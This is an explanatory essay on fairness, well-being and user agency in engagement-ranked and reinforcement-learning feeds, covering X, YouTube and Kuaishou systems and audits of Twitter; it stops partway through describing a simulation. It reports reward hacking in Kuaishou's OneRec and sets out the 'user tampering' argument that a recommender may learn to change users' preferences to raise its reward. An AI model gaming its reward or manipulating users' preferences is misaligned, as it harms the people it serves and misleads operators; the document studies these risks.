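# Fairness, user well-being and user agency in social networks and recommender systems driven by reinforcement learning

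## How a feed is ranked and what reinforcement learning adds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on an online platform, such as posts, videos, accounts to follow and ads. The resulting stream is called the feed. Social networks and video apps train these systems on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits, and place the items they expect to draw the most engagement near the top. Some platforms now also use reinforcement learning, in which a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can include outcomes that occur well after the action in the reward, such as whether the person comes back the next day.

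Critics object to such feeds over fairness, well-being and user agency. A feed can divide attention unfairly among the people who post, or serve some groups of users worse than others. It can lower users' well-being, which researchers measure through reported mood, life satisfaction or mental health. It can also weaken user agency, which is people's ability to direct what they see and to form and act on preferences they endorse.

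These objections vary widely in strength. A critic may mean that using the platform does harm, that ranking by engagement does harm, or that reinforcement learning adds further harm, and evidence for one of these claims often does little to support or refute the others. For example, an experiment that pays people to quit an app measures the effect of the whole app, including friends and notifications, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking. Judging the claim about reinforcement learning requires knowing what it changes in how a feed is ranked and how much platforms use it.

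### From millions of posts to one feed

A model accurate enough to rank a feed well is too slow to run on every item each time someone opens the app, so platforms work in stages. A fast retrieval stage narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, a slower ranking model scores them, and a last stage uses the scores to order the feed.

X (2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail in the documentation to the code of its For You feed, which it released in January and updated in May. Some candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows. The rest come from a "two-tower" model, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted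 accounts. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads the user's past engagement and predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Most are actions a platform welcomes, such as a like, a reply, a repost or time spent looking, but four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

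The score of a post is a weighted sum of these predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Welcome actions have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three actions count.

| | Like | Reply | Block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 10 | −20 | |
| Post 1, predicted probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.28 |
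| Post 2, predicted probability | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.48 |

Post 2 goes first, although fewer people would like it and four times as many would block its author. If the weight on replies is cut from 10 to 1, the scores become 0.10 and 0.03 and Post 1 goes first, even though the predictions are the same. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a good deal of control over the feed, and X has not disclosed them. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted that the January release also lacked the training data and any trained model. The May update added a small trained model, but its documentation still gives no weight values. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann similarly says that preferences visible in earlier versions of the code are now inside a trained model, so reading the code no longer reveals them.

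After scoring, X lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and removes deleted, violent or spam posts. Its ranker predicts each post's probabilities independently of the posts around it. Other platforms evaluate the list as a whole. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, the last stage of the main feed builds about 70 different lists from 60 candidate videos and picks one (*SWIM*, 2026).

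### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Everything so far concerns one post and the response to it. Reinforcement learning starts from a different description of the problem, the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The state $s$ is what the system has recorded about the user up to now.
- The action $a$ is the item it shows.
- The reward $r$ is a number computed from the user's response.
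- The transition $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, once the system has shown item $a$ to a user in state $s$.
- The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses in value for each step it lies in the future.

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which from step $t$ onwards is

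$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a recommender is choosing between two videos, with a discount factor of 0.9. Video A yields a reward of 1.0 now and leaves the user in a state where the next video will yield 0.5. Video B yields only 0.8 now, but the next video will yield 0.9. The return is 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 for A and 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.61 for B. A myopic recommender, which maximises only the response to the next item or page, shows A. A long-horizon recommender, which maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, shows B. B has the higher return at any discount factor above 0.5.

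A myopic system treats the user's state as unaffected by what it showed before. A long-horizon system accounts for how a video changes that state, so the video's effect on the person's later behaviour becomes part of the value of showing it. The formula does not distinguish a video that opened up a subject the user came to love from one that left the user restless and scrolling, because both raise the next reward.

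The "long term" in such systems can also be short. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, treated a music stream as a decision process with a discount of 0.9. The reward for each track was 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction the listener heard. At that discount, a reward ten tracks ahead counts for 35% of its value and one fifty tracks ahead for about half a percent. Their sequences also stop at the end of a listening session, so the calculation includes later tracks in the session but not what the listener does the next month.

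### Learning from logs: the YouTube case

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented attempt to run such a system on a large platform, a recommender that Google put into production at YouTube. The state was a running summary of a user's history, and the action was the choice of one video out of millions. A video that the user did not click earned zero reward. Each recommendation got credit for the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. The learning rule, REINFORCE, is decades old. In outline, it makes each past choice more likely in proportion to the return that came after it.

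A chess program can generate training data by playing itself millions of times, but the only way to find out how a person responds to a video is to show it to them. YouTube's system therefore had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which over-represent whatever those recommenders favoured.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points each and an old system that showed low-reward items more often, with the worst item appearing ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this bias in the logs ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item therefore gets 10 parts in 220, or 4.5% of recommendations, the same as the worst item. Most of the other recommendations go to items with middling rewards.

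Off-policy correction remedies this by multiplying each logged example by the probability that the new policy would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the old policy did. If the old policy showed a video to one user in a hundred and the new one would show it to five in a hundred, each logged showing counts five times. With this weighting, the simulated learner found the best item regardless of how skewed the logs were.

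The correction ratio becomes very large when the old system rarely showed an item, so one lucky click can dominate training. Chen and colleagues at YouTube therefore capped the ratio at about 20. In a live test, a much higher cap reduced watch time by 0.52%. A complete correction would also multiply this ratio by those for all later choices in the sequence, and ten ratios of 2 already give a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current choice and accepted some bias. Matveev and colleagues restored several of the later ratios and obtained higher estimates of session reward, but only on logged data and with a model in place of the listener.

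YouTube also shows a page of videos at once, but the basic method tends to put nearly all its probability on one video. The team's second adjustment multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $K$ is the number of videos the policy draws and $\pi$ is the probability it currently gives the video being updated. With the production value of $K = 16$, the update is multiplied by about 16 for a video with a probability near zero, by about 3 for one at 10%, and by almost zero for one at 50%, which leaves some probability for other videos.

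The team ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare the outcomes. Off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the top-ranked videos. It raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no statistically significant change in watch time. The page-level adjustment then raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

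This work is weaker evidence that YouTube optimises for the long run than people often take it to be. The learned policy was one of many components that nominated candidates, and a separate ranking model decided what reached the screen. More importantly, Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the tests never isolate a gain from the long horizon. In each test, both versions used the same reward over the same hours, nobody varied the discount factor, and the simulations had no user state to change. The 0.85% gain came from a better way of filling a page.

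### OneRec: reinforcement learning without a long horizon

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's OneRec, the largest recent deployment on record. OneRec replaces the chain of retrieval and ranking models with one network that generates recommendations much as a language model generates words. Each video has a code of three tokens, and the network takes a user's history and generates the codes of videos to show. It first learns to imitate the old recommender by predicting items in the platform's logs, and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

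The reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an outcome is. Its branches learn to predict clicks, likes, long views and other behaviour, and a final layer combines these predictions into a single number for each user and video, called the P-Score. The P-Score serves the same purpose as the weighted sum in X's formula, but the predictions can be combined differently for each user. Engineers still tune how much each behaviour counts when the reward model is trained.

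In the reinforcement-learning step, the system takes 1% of the users in the training stream and generates 512 videos for each, which the reward model scores. For each user, the training program subtracts the average of the 512 scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes the videos with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. With three videos scoring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the results would be about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

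OneRec's reward for a video is that video's predicted engagement, and the training objective does not include what the user does afterwards. Matveev and colleagues also interpret OneRec's reinforcement learning as aligning the generator with the reward model, not as optimising long-term reward. In the example above, OneRec would pick video A unless its reward model had absorbed the later value of B. A system can use reinforcement learning without optimising for the long term, but much of the public argument about "reinforcement learning in feeds" assumes the two come together.

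Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. One variant showed the videos the network generated, while the other used the reward model again at serving time to select among them. The retention measure, LT7, tracks how much users return over seven days.

| Change against the old pipeline | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, generation alone | +0.01% | +0.06% |
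| Time in app, with reward-model selection | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Likes, generation alone | −2.00% | −2.64% |
| Likes, with reward-model selection | +2.43% | +1.49% |
| LT7, with reward-model selection | +0.05% | +0.08% |

The generative model alone, already trained with reinforcement learning, roughly matched the old pipeline on time in the app but received fewer likes. Nearly all of the headline gain appeared when the reward model picked the final videos, which amounts to ranking by predicted engagement. In a separate comparison with and without P-Score training, reinforcement learning increased time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite.

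Small percentage gains matter on a platform this large. *SWIM* reports that the main feed has more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it, so a 0.54% gain comes to roughly 39 extra seconds each, or about four million hours a day if it held for everyone. Retention is harder to improve. *ConAlign* (2026), from the same platform, reports that most algorithmic changes there have a negligible or even negative effect on long-term engagement. Still, OneRec's retention gain is not exceptional. *SWIM* reports gains of 0.048% on the same measure and 0.351% in time spent from replacing only the component that chooses among finished lists.

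The OneRec Team reported that in trials that rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would watch a video, watch time rose by around 5% compared with the old system, but the number of videos viewed fell by 13 to 15%. When the model trained on its own fresh output instead of an earlier version's, its predicted reward rose by 5.6%, but actual time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The team attributed the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had found ways to score well that did not correspond to anything users did. OneRec also showed noticeably more videos from content farms, which repackage other people's clips, until the engineers reduced the reward for such videos whenever their share passed a set limit. This change cut their exposure by 9.59%, while time in the app remained stable.

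### How much of this platforms actually run

After the tests, Kuaishou moved about a quarter of requests in its two main feeds to OneRec. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in July 2026, describes the version at Kwai, the company's app in Brazil. Generative retrieval supplies 57% of what users see there, but separate ranking and re-ranking stages still follow it. The team added three specialised generators, for watch time, sharing and new content. In a seven-day test, usage time rose by 0.37% and the number of users still active on day seven by 0.19%. Only the watch-time generator uses reinforcement learning. Its reward is how long a person watched a video compared with that person's own recent videos, so it too measures only the response to one item.

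Judging by its published code, X's ranker is a myopic system trained by ordinary prediction. All fifteen of its predictions concern what a user will do with the current post, and the documentation describes no reward summed over later posts or visits. One prediction is the chance that the user will follow the author. A follow does shape future feeds, but the score counts it as one more immediate action. X describes the release as representative of its internal model, but outsiders cannot check this. Its engineers could also choose the undisclosed weights by watching which settings bring people back, which would make the ranker favor long-run engagement without reinforcement learning.

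Some systems do aim at later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trains Pinterest's recommender on "downstream rewards" and tested it on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks, measuring outcomes that included daily, weekly and monthly active users. Rawat describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send or drop each notification. It replaced an ordinary predictive model that could not capture value arising long after a notification was sent, and it raised both activity and what Facebook counts as meaningful interactions. At the shopping site Taobao, a reinforcement learning system tracked each new product daily during its early period and added its estimate of the product's future value to the usual ranking score.

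Facebook's engineers also built two tests into their platform, and a problem must pass both before optimizing over a long horizon can help. If nothing recorded about users helps predict their next state, the problem is not sequential and a plain predictive score is enough. If no recorded feature both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward, estimating the immediate return of each action is enough.

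Rawat judges that field uses of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare and that few are adequately documented. There may be more uses than the public record shows, because TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube keep their ranking systems proprietary, as PPC Land points out. The record does show that some very large feeds use reinforcement learning, but it does not yet include measurements of how optimizing a large feed over a horizon of weeks or months affects the people using it.

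### The feedback loop

All these systems, including X's, learn from how people responded to items that a recommender had already chosen for them. The model trained on those responses then chooses what people see next, which produces the next round of training data. This feedback loop occurs with or without reinforcement learning.

Suppose two videos are equally good, but the old system showed one nine times as often as the other. Under the uncorrected rule from the YouTube simulation, the new model reproduces the nine-to-one split, and so does the model after it, even though users have shown no preference for either video. If the system always shows only the top-scoring video, the other is never shown and generates no data. Chen and colleagues called this a "rich get richer" effect, and it can widen the inequality of exposure among people who post. It can happen without anyone intending it,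 and even when the objective includes no term for the future. Training over a long horizon also rewards the system for influencing the user's later behaviour, which a myopic system affects only as a by-product.

Reinforcement learning can slightly weaken the feedback loop. The OneRec Team introduced it partly because a model that only imitates the logs cannot do better than the recommender that produced them, whereas a model that generates new candidates and has them scored can learn about videos the old recommender would have passed over. But the scores come from a reward model that was also trained on logged engagement, so past choices still influence the model indirectly.

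Engineers have more direct remedies. YouTube chose videos for 5% of users by drawing at random according to the policy's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable videos. It trained a model partly on their responses, and watch time in that group rose by 0.07%. *ConAlign* corrects for biased training data on Kuaishou and reports more varied feeds and a 0.069% rise in daily active users (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%). Its explanation is that the old training had suppressed users' real interests.

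The loop also complicates the A/B tests behind most of the numbers above. YouTube's test groups were so small that nearly all the training data for the new model came from people using the old one, so the test measured the new policy before it had trained mainly on data it had generated. In Facebook's notification test, the new policy initially did about as well as the old one and improved only as it trained on responses to its own decisions. Results can also get worse over time. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei show in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but still lose value, because some users leave and the engagement figures no longer include them.

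## Engagement and what users value

Maximising engagement serves users only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they value. Revealed preferences, a term from economics, are preferences inferred from people's behaviour. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Reflectively endorsed preferences are what they would want after careful thought, with a clear view of the consequences.

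Suppose a woman opens a video app after work and spends forty minutes on clips of strangers arguing. Her behaviour suggests that she prefers arguments, so a feed that follows her watch time would show her those. If a researcher asked what she would like to see, she would say documentaries and foreign news, partly because she would like to be someone who watches them. She would skip the documentaries if a feed followed her survey answers and showed them to her. If she thought honestly about her last twenty evenings, she would choose ten minutes of cooking videos and then a phone call to her sister.

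Researchers cannot log the choice a user would make on reflection, so they tend to use stated preferences instead, as Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) do in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. This is often reasonable, but it gives the wrong answer for users whose stated preferences differ from what they would choose on reflection.

### The case for engagement

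The argument for maximising engagement depends on users choosing what they like and leaving when they are unhappy. If they do both, a platform that maximises engagement will end up serving its users, whatever its motives.

Experiments give this defence some support. Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more than people with chronological ones. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the figures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with specialists from seven platforms. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over the next three months their time fell on average by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about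 38% fewer posts a day.

The ranked feeds in these experiments used many signals besides predicted engagement, so their results can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone. Time spent is also just another measure of behaviour. Citing it as proof that people value the ranked feed assumes that behaviour shows what people value, which is what the defence has to establish.

Anger is the clearest case in which people engage with content they don't like. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* reports that people interact more with political posts that challenge their views than with posts that match them, a "confrontation effect" seen in data from Twitter, Facebook and online experiments. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the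 content".

The gap extends beyond anger to the reliability of news. The 20 young adults whom Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed feeds that put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers interviewed only people who had this gap, so the interviews show how people experience it but not how common it is.

### One user, two selves

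People can keep choosing things they do not value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. The paper models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still goes wrong because it observes how much they consume and not how much they benefit, so removing the profit motive would not fix the problem.

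In a simplified example where a user continues after each item with probability $c$, the expected number of items is $1/(1-c)$.

| | Value per item | Chance of continuing | Expected items | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Feed B | −0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | −5 |

A platform that maximises items viewed picks feed B, which leaves the user worse off than no feed at all.

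The full model explains why the user carries on. Each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgment counts as what the person really wants. With probability $p$, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves to the next item without deliberating. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value $v$ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest survives with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what the user could have done with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. For anyone who opens the app, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

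$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items they went on to consume after they had lost interest, each of which costs time and gives nothing back. With $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, a feed with no moreishness is the same as feed A. Making it more moreish has this effect:

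| Moreishness $p$ | Expected items | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The user's reflective self foresees how a session will go and opens the app only if the visit won't leave the user worse off. If a platform kept raising $p$, engagement would triple, peaking at the point where the user gains nothing from a visit, and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this drop to explain why heavy users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

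Feed B would have no users in this model, because anyone who foresaw a loss of 5 would never open it. It could still have users who misjudge how the session will go, or who open the app for some other reason, such as a message. Kleinberg and colleagues also mention that links shared on other platforms can show people content before the reflective self has a chance to refuse.

A platform cannot tell from session length alone which kind of feed it has. Raising $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.83, with no moreishness, also produces six items per session, but gives the user a net value of 12 instead of 0.

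Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the most valuable one for only two reasons. Either the engaging feed is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good proxy for value when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose moreishness $p$ never exceeds 0.1, every feed's average value is within 0.1 of 3, and the most valuable feed has two items and is worth about 4. By their formula, maximising engagement then reduces the value to the user by at most about 0.74.

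Minimising moreishness can leave users worse off, because the content that hooks them may also be content they enjoy more. Platforms need evidence besides session length, such as the number of visitors. In the example above, someone whose time is worth 1.5 per item instead of 1 stops visiting when $p$ reaches two-thirds, while the other users' sessions keep getting longer. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign.

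### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want, an audit of Twitter (now X) published as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported that many people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys, and that on average 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

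The effects are in standard deviations of participants' averages in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
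| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people only slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose to the newest ones, even though the ranking system had detailed records of each user's behaviour. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest posts. The researchers had expected readers of the ranked feed to be happier and less angry, because platforms select ranking systems that keep people coming back. These readers did report more happiness (+0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

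The audit tests ranking by engagement and has no bearing on reinforcement learning, because Twitter's system at the time predicted ten kinds of response to a single tweet. The audit captured feeds at one moment, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

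The team then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had already rated. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common.

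People may sincerely want a feed that agrees with them, so ranking posts by what they say they want could show them less from the other side. In a simulation, Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so it gives little idea of what such a feed would contain if it drew on the whole platform.

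A newer audit suggests that the mismatch comes from the ranking. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, surveyed 715 US users of X in the autumn of 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and tolerance. A language model labelled the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The researchers compared each person's ordering of the values with the ordering in the posts, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). Posts from accounts that people followed scored +0.30. The values that the ranking amplified among those same posts scored −0.15 on average (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative score for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

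Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not match them, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they oppose, and that the ranking system then treats their replies as demand for more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the results for likes and reposts suggest the opposite, so the problem seems to be limited to particular kinds of engagement.

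This is weaker evidence of unwanted posts than Milli and colleagues' direct question, since someone who values tolerance may still want to know what intolerant politicians are doing. The data on replies are also limited, because all the labelled engagement came from 149 people, and the study did not test the explanation causally. Comments by X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, have since supported it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. He added that X no longer favours replies in general, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after X gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times their former weight. If he is right, a platform can keep ranking by engagement and still remove much of the mismatch by changing which engagement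 it counts.

### Whether unhappy users leave

A platform that tracks how many users return might learn to stop showing them things they click on but regret. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, takes this view, reasoning that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare.

Two cases in Cunningham and colleagues' report support it. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages that exist to carry ads. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years its overall activity was lower. YouTube instead demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and then risen.

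So users do turn away from low-quality content, but slowly. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one to two weeks, which would probably have favoured the clickbait at Facebook and the tabloid videos at YouTube. A reinforcement learning recommender could learn to avoid such content if its reward covered many months, but it would miss the reversal if its horizon ended with the session, or even after a week.

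High engagement is also poor evidence that people will return. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) presents a model in which a lower chance of users returning typically reduces a platform's revenue but can raise engagement when the platform selects content optimally.

Retention best reflects what users value when they deliberately choose to stay and can easily leave. A Netflix subscriber has an occasion to reconsider whenever the monthly bill arrives, while someone who opens a free app out of habit, or because their friends are on it, has fewer such occasions. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self always decides whether to visit, and they leave habit formation to future work. Measurements of self-control problems suggest that this limitation matters.

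Better measurement would not remove another limit, which is that people stay as long as a service is better than their alternatives, even if it could be far better for them. In the table above, the user with a moreishness of 0.75 still gains 1 from each visit and keeps coming back, although the same app could have given them 4.

### How far to trust what people say

Survey answers are noisy and few, so engagement's defenders can also argue that they are worse data. One platform at the workshop said that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual survey responses, so they explained about 4% of the variation. This is a serious objection to ranking one person's feed purely by predicted answers, but a much less serious one to an audit that averages over hundreds of people, because random errors largely cancel out.

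A small survey can also be useful without being used to train a ranker. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length, the platform can trust its engagement data more. If satisfaction falls after a certain point, the content is probably too moreish. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set weights on the values they wanted in their feeds, instead of having them rate posts one at a time. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched personal values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds.

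Self-flattery is harder to deal with because it pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. It is most likely when the respectable answer is obvious, as when people are asked whether they want accurate news. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it by asking participants to design a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves.

The desire to look good is a less convincing explanation of the Twitter audit's results. The feed built from participants' own answers contained about as many attacks on their political opponents as the engagement feed did. Participants who were trying to look good would presumably have rejected those attacks too.

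## Why a recommender may learn to change its users' preferences

Surveys and engagement records both measure preferences that users already have, but a feed may also change those preferences. A preference shift is a change in what a user likes or believes that comes about because of what the system showed. Some researchers worry that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning could learn to cause such shifts because the changed users yield more reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in 2019, and the argument for it has four premises:

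1. The system receives reward for future engagement as well as for the next click.
2. What the system shows people changes their preferences.
3. People with some of these changed preferences engage more.
4. Training can find a policy that brings the changes about.

Nobody at the company has to intend any of this, because training favours whatever raises total reward.

### User tampering as a path to reward

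Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formalised the argument and named the behaviour user tampering. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what among the system's decisions, its reward and other relevant factors. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had shown how to identify a system's incentives from such a diagram.

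The simplest diagram of a feed has an arrow from each recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour, and another from that behaviour to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain what this leaves out with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a box for preferences that the system cannot observe. These preferences affect later clicks, and earlier recommendations may affect the preferences, which creates a second route to reward:

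$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{hidden preferences} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to more reward. Let $U$ be the reward, $X$ the variable, $o$ what the system observes when it decides, and $X_d$ the value $X$ would take if the system made decision $d$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

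$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

On the left, $X$ responds to decision $d$ while everything else responds to the decision the system actually made. Suppose a user sees a calm post, but her opinions change as if she had seen an inflammatory one. If that would alter her expected clicks, the system has an incentive to control her opinions.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The feed diagram has such a path through hidden preferences. But "allows" means only that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the arrows. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and its arrow from feed to preferences could stand for a large effect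 or a negligible one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can influence a hidden preference and would increase its expected reward by doing so. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The definition of exploiting is broad enough to include a recommender that had learned to vary its topics because people tire of repetition, although few users would object to this. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can train a system on people who are unaffected by recommendations.

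User tampering differs from the similar problem of reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function so that the same outcomes score higher. In a feed, the rule that turns clicks into reward stays fixed, but the system changes how many clicks it gets by changing the user, who is part of its environment. The difference matters because several proposed remedies for reward tampering require that a hidden quantity, here the user's preferences, has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender cannot meet that condition, since it learns from clicks, which depend on preferences.

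As another remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the feed would then ignore an interest in politics that the user had developed independently. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that the recommender may still influence people in a goal-directed way, depending on how engineers obtain the user model.

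### A simulated recommender that learned to provoke

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation to see whether a learner would exploit user tampering. Each simulated user received 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The five users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user clicked left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.1. The centrist clicked centrist posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.2.

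Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated left- and right-wing users to become more likely to click posts from their own side whenever they saw a post from the opposing side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this polarising response on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The simulation tests what a recommender learns to do if people respond this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

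The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. Its only inputs were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked. Each click earned a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.999, so a click 30 posts ahead kept 97% of its value.

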